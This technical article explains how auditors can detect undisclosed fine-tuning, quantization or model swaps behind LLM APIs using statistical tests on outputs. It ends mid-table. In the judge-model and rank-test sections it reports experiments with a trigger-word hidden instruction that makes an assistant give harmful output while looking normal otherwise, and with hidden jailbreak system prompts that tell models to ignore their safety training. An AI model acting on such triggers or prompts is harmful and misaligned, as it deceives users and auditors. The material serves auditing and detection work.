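# Detecting undisclosed fine-tuning of a deployed AI model from its outputs alone

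## Fine-tuning, API access and six questions a test can answer

Providers, the organisations that run large language models, mostly sell access to the models and keep them on their own computers. A customer's program sends a prompt to an API, the interface through which the model receives requests and returns replies. The provider can retrain the model, replace it with another, or remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and the customer's program will keep working as before. Detecting undisclosed fine-tuning means noticing such a change from the replies alone. An auditor is anyone outside the provider who tries to do this, such as a customer, researcher, regulator or rival.

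Customers, researchers and regulators have different reasons to check which model they are dealing with. Customers pay more for larger models, and a provider can save money by answering with a smaller one, though it may also reroute requests under heavy load with no ill intent, as Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Researchers publish benchmark scores measured through somebody else's API, a practice that *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) discusses, and those scores mislead if the API served a different model. Regulators tend to get involved after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be a poisoned fine-tuning set,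 a model update or a corrupted document store, but an outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs. Undisclosed changes do occur, and some rules may require providers to disclose them.

### From prompt to reply

A language model writes in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

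$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that many APIs let the customer choose. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ the top token has probability 0.637. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises that to 0.869, and raising $T$ to 2 cuts it to 0.453. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so APIs that accept that setting usually pick the highest-scoring token each time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

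Someone who sees only a model's replies can treat the model as a probability distribution over replies for each prompt. Each reply is one draw from that distribution, so two different replies to the same prompt are not evidence that the model has changed.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, but on most services it doesn't. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason identical requests get different answers.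 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause, which is that the software selects different multiplication routines on different generations of GPU, the chips that run these models, and each routine rounds differently.

The shifts are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, one is enough to change which token the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies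 were identical, but generation was slower.

Reading token probabilities instead of text doesn't avoid this problem, because the probabilities also vary, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). All of this variation is honest, since it occurs even when the provider serves exactly the promised weights.

### What changes the weights

Training sets a model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns text into scores. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples, and full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

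LoRA is the cheap form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, so that a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, with $r$ often a single-digit number. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers. LoRA with $r = 2$ adjusts about 49,000. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the file that holds the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The provider can add $BA$ into $W_0$ once and serve the sum, which then runs at the same speed as the original, so response times won't give a merged LoRA away. Nor does cheap mean feeble: according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

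Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually do it by fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), reviewing earlier research, describes safety training as shallow and cheap to reverse, and notes that even benign training data can degrade it.

Quantization also changes the weights without any training. The provider stores each weight at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves memory and slightly shifts the output probabilities.

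A system prompt does not change a model's weights. It is text that the provider or the customer places before the user's message, often hidden from the user, and it can change the model's tone, its subject matter and even the name it gives for itself. Temperature, batch size and choice of chip do not change the weights either. The effects of these factors are easy to confuse. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the system prompt, so experiments that ran past midnight sent the model different text before and after. The resulting differences looked just like a hardware effect.

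### What counts as an output

Auditors work at three levels of access. With text-only access, they see only the returned text. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. At the highest level, auditors have the weights. The auditing literature uses broader categories. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, and white-box access as access to the whole system, including the ability to fine-tune it. It classes log probabilities as grey-box access, although many ordinary customers have been able to get them. Black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

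An API that returns log probabilities gives a tester far more information per request than one that returns only text. Suppose a model gives some token a probability of 0.6. An API with log probabilities returns that number (as its natural logarithm, −0.51) after one request. Estimating it to within three percentage points from text alone takes about a thousand replies.

Auditors can't count on getting the richer output. When Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven providers in March 2025, seven returned the log probability of at least one token per position and four returned none. Newer models have often been more restrictive. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for request settings differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a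 user quotes the API's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but still got log probabilities from GPT-5.1. Auditors can also lose control over sampling. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that the model now ignores.

"Outputs alone" therefore covers the text an ordinary request returns, the log probabilities where the API supplies them, and the response time, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun also count as observable. It excludes the served model's weights and internal activations, the provider's training records and server logs, and any system prompt the provider keeps hidden. It usually also excludes a reasoning model's raw intermediate steps. Anthropic's *migration guide*, for example, describes a "thinking" field that is empty unless the customer asks for a summary.

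These limits apply only to the served model. If the provider advertises an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the auditor can run a genuine copy locally and study it in any detail.

### A test with two bags of coin flips

A language model asked to flip a coin and answer "heads" or "tails" has a probability for each word, say 0.6 for "heads". An auditor has a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or a trusted earlier record, and wants to know whether an API serves the same model. The auditor collects 100 answers from each and gets 58 heads from one and 71 from the other.

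The null hypothesis is the dull explanation, that both bags came from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues state it for whole replies. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the API's, then the null hypothesis is

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for the prompts on the auditor's list. Cai and colleagues label the same hypothesis "Honest Provider".

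Before looking at the bags, the auditor commits to raising the alarm if the two counts of heads differ by 14 or more. If both models answer "heads" with probability 0.6, a gap that large occurs by chance about 5% of the time. This is the false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging a provider that did nothing wrong. An auditor who ran the test every day would accuse an honest provider about 18 times a year.

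The gap here is 13, so there is no alarm. This doesn't show that the models match, because the test may be weak. A test's power is its chance of flagging a real change of a given kind at a stated false-alarm rate. Suppose fine-tuning had moved the probability of "heads" from 0.6 to 0.7. With 100 answers per bag, the rule catches that change about 30% of the time. With 1,000 answers per bag, and a threshold of 44 to keep false alarms near 5%, it catches the change more than 99% of the time. But the larger test would catch a move from 0.6 to 0.62 only about 14% of the time. If fine-tuning didn't change the distribution of coin answers at all, more samples won't help, and the auditor needs a different prompt. A power figure therefore means little without the type of change, the number of samples and the false-alarm rate.

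Researchers often report AUC instead, which needs no threshold. Each model is scored by how far its count lies from the reference count, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The 100-flip test has a respectable-looking AUC of about 0.74 against the move to 0.7, but it misses 70% of such changes at a 5% false-alarm rate. Anyone who means to accuse a company based on a test should care more about its miss rate at a given false-alarm rate than about its AUC.

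A test can flag a model whose weights haven't changed, because it compares output distributions, while the auditor usually cares about weights. If a new batch of chips shifts the probability of "heads" from 0.600 to 0.601, a test with about four million flips per sample will usually detect the difference, even though the provider is still serving the model it promised. A practical test has to allow for differences that don't matter, for instance by measuring how much unmodified copies of the model differ from one another.

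### Six questions

An alarm from the coin test indicates only that two sets of replies came from different distributions. People who suspect a provider often want to know something else, and what they need for comparison depends on the question.

| Question about the served model | What the auditor needs for comparison |
|---|---|
| Is it the same as a reference copy? | A trusted copy that the auditor can query with the same prompts and settings |
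| Has it changed since a given date? | Replies that the auditor saved from the same API before that date |
| Which known model is it? | Sample replies from every candidate model |
| Which model does it descend from? | Replies from the possible ancestors, and from unrelated models to show how much resemblance arises by chance |
| Which data did its developer train it on? | The suspected data, and similar data that the developer certainly did not use |
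| Has it lost its safety training? | A set of harmful requests, and a record of how the intact model answers them |

Suppose a provider advertises a well-known open-weight model, but in March it fine-tunes the model on a large collection of court judgments and starts serving the result without telling anyone. An auditor who compares the API with the released weights should find that they differ. An auditor who has saved replies since February should see a change, while one who began in April sees none, and both are right because the model changed in March. If an auditor asks which known model the API is serving, the best answer from any list is still the advertised one, which could reassure a customer who ought to be worried. The advertised model is also the answer to which model the served one was derived from, and in that case the answer is correct.

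The training data is harder to identify because the court judgments are public, and the original model's initial training may well have included them. Evidence that the served model was trained on the judgments would therefore not establish that anyone fine-tuned it on them.

It is still unknown whether the model's safety training survived the fine-tuning. The provider did not intend to remove it, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken it. Finding out requires a separate test with harmful requests.

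Suppose the provider had only added a system prompt telling the model to act as a careful legal assistant, without changing the weights. The replies would focus more on law, and a comparison with the reference copy could still flag the model as fine-tuned.

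## Is the served model the same as a reference copy?

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the advertised model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the API and compare the replies. Two published tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test, turn that comparison into a yes-or-no answer with a false-alarm rate the auditor chooses. Both check whether the two sets of replies come from the same distribution, not whether the two models have the same weights or do equally well on a benchmark.

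### Equal distributions, equal weights and equal scores

Two models have equal output distributions if, for every prompt, each possible reply is as likely from one model as from the other. An auditor cannot try every prompt, so the null hypothesis of Gao and colleagues is that the distributions are equal on the auditor's list of prompts. A test that uses only Wikipedia extracts as prompts therefore cannot detect a difference that appears only on medical questions.

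A served model can have the same weights as the reference copy and still produce a different distribution of replies, because a hidden system prompt or a different temperature also changes the output. Matching distributions on the auditor's prompts don't rule out different weights, since a provider could train a model to behave differently only when a rare word appears, and a test that never uses the word may find nothing.

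Benchmark scores are much coarser than distributions. A score is the share of questions a model gets right, so two models can reach the same score by getting different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that when models were compressed, for instance by quantization, many answers flipped between right and wrong while overall accuracy barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used published question-by-question results to compare compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a task. The two scores were identical in 145 pairings, and in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

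One of Singh's own experiments shows how the cancelling works. Singh quantized the model Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits by two different methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over five repeats, their scores were only 0.58 points apart. But the first version was right and the second wrong on 9.1% of the problems, and the reverse was true for 8.5%. It would have taken about 2,730 problems to establish even that the two accuracies lie within two points of each other.

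A low benchmark score is also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame the score on that setting, and that an auditor limited to a few benchmark runs may not notice a quantized substitute.

### Asking a stronger model to judge the replies

If scores are too coarse, an auditor might use a capable AI model to read the replies and notice whether something is wrong. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They built AI assistants from six components, including the model and the system prompt, and altered one component at a time. In one of the six alterations, they replaced the declared model with another, for example swapping a Qwen model with 14 billion weights for one with 7 billion. Several kinds of evaluator then decided whether each answer was acceptable.

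OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, acting as a judge, accepted 98.6% of answers from swapped models and 99.7% of those from untouched assistants. Across all six alterations it accepted 94.1% of answers, while a simple rule-based scorer accepted 88.6%. GPT-5-nano accepted more answers because it was better at recognising correct ones, and most of the altered assistants' answers were correct. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering instead, it flagged 54.0% of the answers from untouched assistants and 52.6% of those from assistants with an altered prompt. An altered assistant can even score higher than the original, as when Qwen2.5-7B scored 100% on tasks where the declared model, Llama-3.1-8B, had scored 92.8%.

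Large downgrades were detectable. When a model with 1.5 billion weights replaced one with 7 billion, a strict scorer that also checked the format accepted only 38.3% of the answers. The tasks were mostly synthetic, and none of the six alterations was fine-tuning. The problem should still carry over, because a fine-tuned model can give good answers and a judge that grades replies one at a time has nothing to compare them with.

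Su and colleagues also prove limits on what any test of outputs can achieve. For a single prompt, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of replies. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of this distance over the auditor's prompts. After $N$ replies, the chance that a test flags the altered system (its power) can exceed the chance that it flags the original (its false-alarm rate) by at most $N\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 replies, that is ten percentage points. No number of replies helps if $\varepsilon$ is zero, but if it is above zero, some test will succeed with a number of replies proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the test in their proof requires knowing in advance which replies to count, and a real auditor doesn't know that.

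The same researchers built an assistant meant to have $\varepsilon = 0$. Its system prompt contained a hidden instruction to misbehave whenever a trigger word appeared. On ordinary tasks it always made the same decisions as the unmodified assistant, but on 58 prompts containing the trigger it gave harmful output 81% of the time. Identical decisions don't guarantee identical output distributions, so comparing the full wording might still have detected the hidden instruction on ordinary tasks.

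### Model Equality Testing, step by step

Gao and colleagues compare the full wording. Their test needs only text from each side, and it has four steps.

The auditor first sends the same prompts to the reference copy and the API, using the same sampling settings, and typically collects ten replies per prompt from each.

The second step measures how alike any two replies to the same prompt are. The researchers' preferred measure, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

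$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length in tokens, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Software pads shorter replies with a special token.

The third step combines these counts into a distance between the reference's distribution $P$ and the API's distribution $Q$, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\;y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')]$$

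Each of the first two terms is the average similarity between two replies from the same side. The last term is twice the average similarity between a reply from one side and a reply from the other. If both sides serve the same distribution, an API reply resembles a reference reply as much, on average, as two reference replies resemble each other, so the terms cancel.

Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word description of the sea, each word is one token, and the auditor collects three replies a side.

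| Reference copy | API |
|---|---|
| cold and grey | cold but calm |
| cold and deep | wide but calm |
| wide and grey | cold but deep |

Among the reference replies, the first and second share two positions ("cold" and "and"), the first and third share two, and the second and third share one, so the average is 5/3. The API replies also average 5/3. Of the nine pairs that cross the table, most share one position or none, and the total is 6, for an average of 2/3. The estimated distance is

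$$\tfrac{5}{3} + \tfrac{5}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$$

The fourth step is to check whether a distance of 2 is larger than chance would produce. If the two sides serve the same model, the labels "reference" and "API" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give distances just as large. Six replies can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. The actual split gives 2, as does the same split with the labels swapped. The other 18 give at most 0.89, and many give a negative distance, which means the groups are more alike than chance would make them. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the actual one, here 2 out of 20, or 0.10.

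With three replies from each side, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, so an auditor who insists on a 5% false-alarm rate can't raise the alarm even if one side always writes "and" and the other always writes "but". With ten replies from each side, there are 184,756 ways to split them into two equal groups, so a strong result becomes possible. The software tries a random selection of these splits instead of all of them. An auditor who can query the reference freely can instead draw many pairs of samples from the reference alone and measure how far apart they fall. Gao and colleagues did this for their main results and found that shuffling the replies gave similar power.

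The Hamming kernel is known to miss some differences between models, because the distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one model might answer "hot tea" or "iced coffee" with equal probability, and another "hot coffee" or "iced tea" with equal probability. Both start with "hot" half the time and end with "tea" half the time, so the Hamming distance between them is zero, although they never give the same reply.

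Other kernels don't have this blind spot. The simplest counts two replies as alike only if they match completely, and with enough samples it will detect any difference. But long replies rarely match completely, so a small sample contains almost no matches to count. In one comparison, with 25 Wikipedia prompts and ten replies to each, the complete-match kernel detected a 4-bit version of a model 5% of the time, while the Hamming kernel detected it 93% of the time.

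### What Model Equality Testing detected

The researchers first tried the test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With 250 replies of up to 50 tokens from each model and a 5% false-alarm rate, median power was 77.4%, but results varied widely. The test always caught an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but caught an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, little more than the false-alarm rate.

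Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so each training step moved the weights very little. They trained one version on Wikipedia passages and the other on computer code, then tested both with prompts from Wikipedia. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test's power was already above 50% for both versions. Power was higher, and rose sooner, for the version trained on Wikipedia.

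The result for code matters most to an auditor, who usually can't know what a provider trained on. All of a model's replies depend on the same weights, so training on one subject also slightly changes the probabilities on others. In the earlier example, an auditor might detect the provider's undisclosed training on court judgments without using any legal prompts. I would be cautious about generalizing, however, because the result comes from one model of modest size, and with power just above 50%, the test misses nearly half of such changes.

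In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, covering nine providers and four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model served by one provider. To be fair to providers, they ran the reference copy at two common numerical precisions and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% and repeated each test on ten samples.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four models at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Some verdicts were close. Amazon's Llama-3 70B failed because repeated tests rejected it 58% of the time, while Replicate's passed with a rejection rate of 48%. Every endpoint at Together passed, and the paper discloses that Liang, one of its three authors, co-founded that company. The most expensive single audit cost 93 cents.

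The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Perplexity's replies were also less varied. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, its model gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the reference copy varied them. Either a lower temperature or fine-tuning could cause that, and the test can't distinguish between them. Similar benchmark scores can also hide a difference between models. The Fireworks endpoint scored 0.68 on a set of coding problems and the full-precision reference scored 0.67, yet the test rejected it as a match on those same problems in all ten samples. These results describe the services as they were in 2024 and don't show what the companies serve today.

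### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider might notice someone requesting ten replies to each of a few prompts, because that is an unusual pattern of traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduces a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The prompts can be ordinary, and the experiments mostly used real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

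For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the API and 100 from the reference copy, then gives all 101 a score. The score measures how predictable the reply is to the reference model. At every position, the reference model orders its whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the token that actually appears has some rank in that order. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. A reply of four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores

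$$\frac{\ln 1 + \ln 1 + \ln 3 + \ln 2}{4} \approx 0.45$$

A reply made only of first choices scores 0. The researchers chose this score because, of the five they tried, including plain log probability, it best separated altered models from originals.

The next step places the API's reply among the 100 reference replies. If $s$ is its score,

$$r = \frac{(\text{reference scores below } s) + U \times (\text{reference scores equal to } s)}{100}$$

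where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 reference replies score lower, 6 score the same and $U$ comes out as 0.5, then $r = (62 + 3)/100 = 0.65$.

If the API serves the reference model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 100. Over many prompts, the values of $r$ should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values bunch near 1 if the reference model assigns low probability to the served model's word choices, and near 0 if it assigns them unusually high probability.

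The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is. The auditor sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th of them, $r_{(i)}$, with $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$, the place where it would fall if the spread were perfectly even. The statistic adds up the squared gaps, plus a small constant that depends only on $n$:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

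With five prompts, the even places are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If an API gives 0.12, 0.31, 0.48, 0.73 and 0.88, each value is close to its even place, and $\omega^2$ is about 0.02. If another API gives 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, $\omega^2$ is about 0.56. For five values from an honest provider, $\omega^2$ exceeds roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the second API fails the test. A real audit in the paper uses 100 prompts, with 100 API requests and 10,000 replies from the local copy.

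This test can also miss some changes, because it reduces each reply to one number and different replies can have the same score. The researchers' proof that an even spread implies equal distributions assumes that every reply has a different score, which the average log-rank doesn't guarantee.

Neither test involves reproducing a particular reply, so the auditor doesn't need the provider to reveal its random seed, the number that fixes which tokens the software draws. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with checks that use a shared seed.

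### What the rank test detected

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that answered anywhere from none to all of their requests with an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. They call the result "power AUC". A useless test has a power AUC of about 0.05, because it raises an alarm 5% of the time whatever the provider does, whereas guessing scores 0.5 on the AUC described earlier. They compared the test with the MMD test, using the same number of API replies for both.

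| Change to the served model | Rank test, average power | MMD test, average power |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompts, two models | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test detected 8-bit quantization no better than chance on two of the three models. A customer may not mind the quantization, since replies that are so hard to tell apart are probably about as useful. But the test would also miss a fine-tune that changed the replies as little as 8-bit quantization does.

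The jailbreak prompts were hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers tried three of them on each of two models, and the rank test easily detected all six combinations, even though the weights were exactly the promised ones. A detection is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the model was fine-tuned.

To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B with LoRA for five passes over 500 examples from either Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, or BeaverTails, which they used as a source of harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected a change within the first pass in all four combinations of model and dataset, and had higher average power than the MMD test throughout. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the rate in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. LoRA usually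 needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the two results are hard to compare directly, but this was not an especially small change.

The test flagged the models trained on harmless instructions as well as those trained on harmful ones. A test of equality should flag both, since both differ from the reference. A positive result therefore doesn't show whether the change is dangerous, and the p-value can't distinguish a model trained to be more polite from one trained to help with crimes.

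The two tests mostly agreed on live services, but a trivial difference in output can cause the MMD test to reject a model. It rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and because the MMD test compares characters by position, the missing space shifted every later character. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

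Later work found that both tests work on easy cases but do worse on harder ones. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-ran them on 630 pairs of different models. Each test distinguished every pair, but both often wrongly flagged honest providers that had only added a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) found that once the thresholds allowed for such honest settings, neither test could detect a provider that swapped the model on 10% of 200 requests.

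### The need for a faithful copy

Both tests treat the reference as correct, so a mistake in setting it up looks like misconduct by the provider. The reference needs the right prompt template as well as the right weights, because chat models expect each conversation in a fixed format. Gao and colleagues found that the default template for Llama-3.1 inserted the current date, while the providers' versions apparently did not. They noticed because the APIs reported different prompt token counts from their own, and they switched templates to match. Otherwise, they might have accused every provider of tampering. Llama-3.1 405B was too large for them to run themselves, so for that model they could only compare providers with one another.

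Closed models are harder to check because their developers don't release the weights. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their test, which needs an authentic copy running locally. Wang and colleagues note that when someone other than the developer sells access, the developer's official API can serve as the reference. This can work for the MMD test, which needs only text, but the rank test also needs the reference model's log probabilities, which many official APIs don't return.

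Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, compared three unofficial resellers with the official APIs. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. They stress that such a gap shows that the reseller doesn't reproduce the official service, but doesn't show why or which model is answering.

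The official API is not a useful reference for a customer who doubts the developer. If the developer fine-tunes the model behind that API, the reference changes with it, and an honest reseller's model will still match.

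## Has the model changed since it was last checked?

An auditor who has no trusted copy of a model can still use change detection, which takes an endpoint's replies from one date as the reference and tests whether its later replies come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is again $P = Q$, but $P$ and $Q$ are now the distributions of the same endpoint's replies at two different times. The auditor doesn't need the weights, so this works on closed models, including those that only the developer serves.

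Comparing new replies with saved ones can't reveal a change made before the first check, because the saved replies already come from the altered model. Later tests will pass as long as nothing else changes. The auditor also can't collect more reference replies once the model has changed, so they have to choose suitable prompts and save enough replies at the start.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests would wrongly flag an unchanged model about 438 times a year. Hourly monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold. Each check also has to be very cheap.

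### Repeating a benchmark

The obvious way to look for changes is to give the model the same test at two different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. It also called almost every number composite, which alone gives a score near 50% because half of the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

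Chen and colleagues concluded that customers should monitor these services continuously, but their study measured the effects of a known update by comparing two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to continuous monitoring by recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day.

Benchmarks are too expensive to repeat often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, for five dollars a day, and that its author gave up after 40 days. The paper's own method can monitor an endpoint for a year for less than a dollar.

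### Log probability tracking

The auditor sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers don't depend on which token is sampled. They still vary between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, so a change in one number doesn't prove that the model has changed.

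To deal with the wobble, the auditor collects $N$ responses on each occasion and compares averages. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in the earlier responses and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ its average in the later ones. The test statistic is the average gap over all the tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Sometimes a token appears on one response's list but not on another's. The test then assigns the token the lowest value on the list it is missing from, since it can't have been more probable than that.

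Suppose an API lists three tokens, and an auditor has averages from February and March.

| First token | February | March | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.52 | −0.61 | 0.09 |
| "It" | −1.90 | −1.72 | 0.18 |
| "X" | −2.75 | −3.05 | 0.30 |

Here $S = 0.57/3 = 0.19$. To test whether random variation could explain this value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the $2N$ responses between the two months, as in Model Equality Testing, and counts how often a random split gives an $S$ at least as large.

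The letter "x" works as a prompt even though it is unrelated to the training data, because fine-tuning on one subject also changes the replies on others. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest. The test misses changes that don't affect the first token. For example, it might not detect that a provider had shortened replies by making the model more likely to stop.

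### How small a change the test detects

Earlier evaluations had mostly used a handful of altered models. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, with 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. To make each version, they either fine-tuned the model for 1 to 512 steps (with or without LoRA), deleted a share of its weights, or added random noise to them. Each fine-tuning step used one real conversation between a person and GPT-4. They chose these conversations because they resemble what the models already write, so training on them should be hard to detect.

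The researchers tested log probability tracking against Model Equality Testing and against a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, with ten replies per prompt from each version of the model. To make the random variation in the outputs realistic, they mixed their "x" requests with simulated traffic from other users.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
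| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reply to each prompt every hour, so comparing ten replies with ten others needs 20 hours of monitoring. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, and tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is that it costs about two thousand times less.

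An AUC averaged over a whole benchmark depends on how many of the changes are easy to detect, so the thresholds for particular changes are more informative. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only once the researchers had deleted half the model's weights. The algebra questions reached it at one sixteenth, and log probability tracking at about one in a thousand, the smallest share they tried. Tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one conversation at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. No provider would bother to make so small a change, so full fine-tunes that serve a purpose should be well above what tracking needs to detect them.

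### Why LoRA is harder to detect

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the weights. They measured this distance as the square root of the summed squared weight changes between the original Qwen2.5-0.5B and its fine-tuned versions.

| Training steps | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Ratio |
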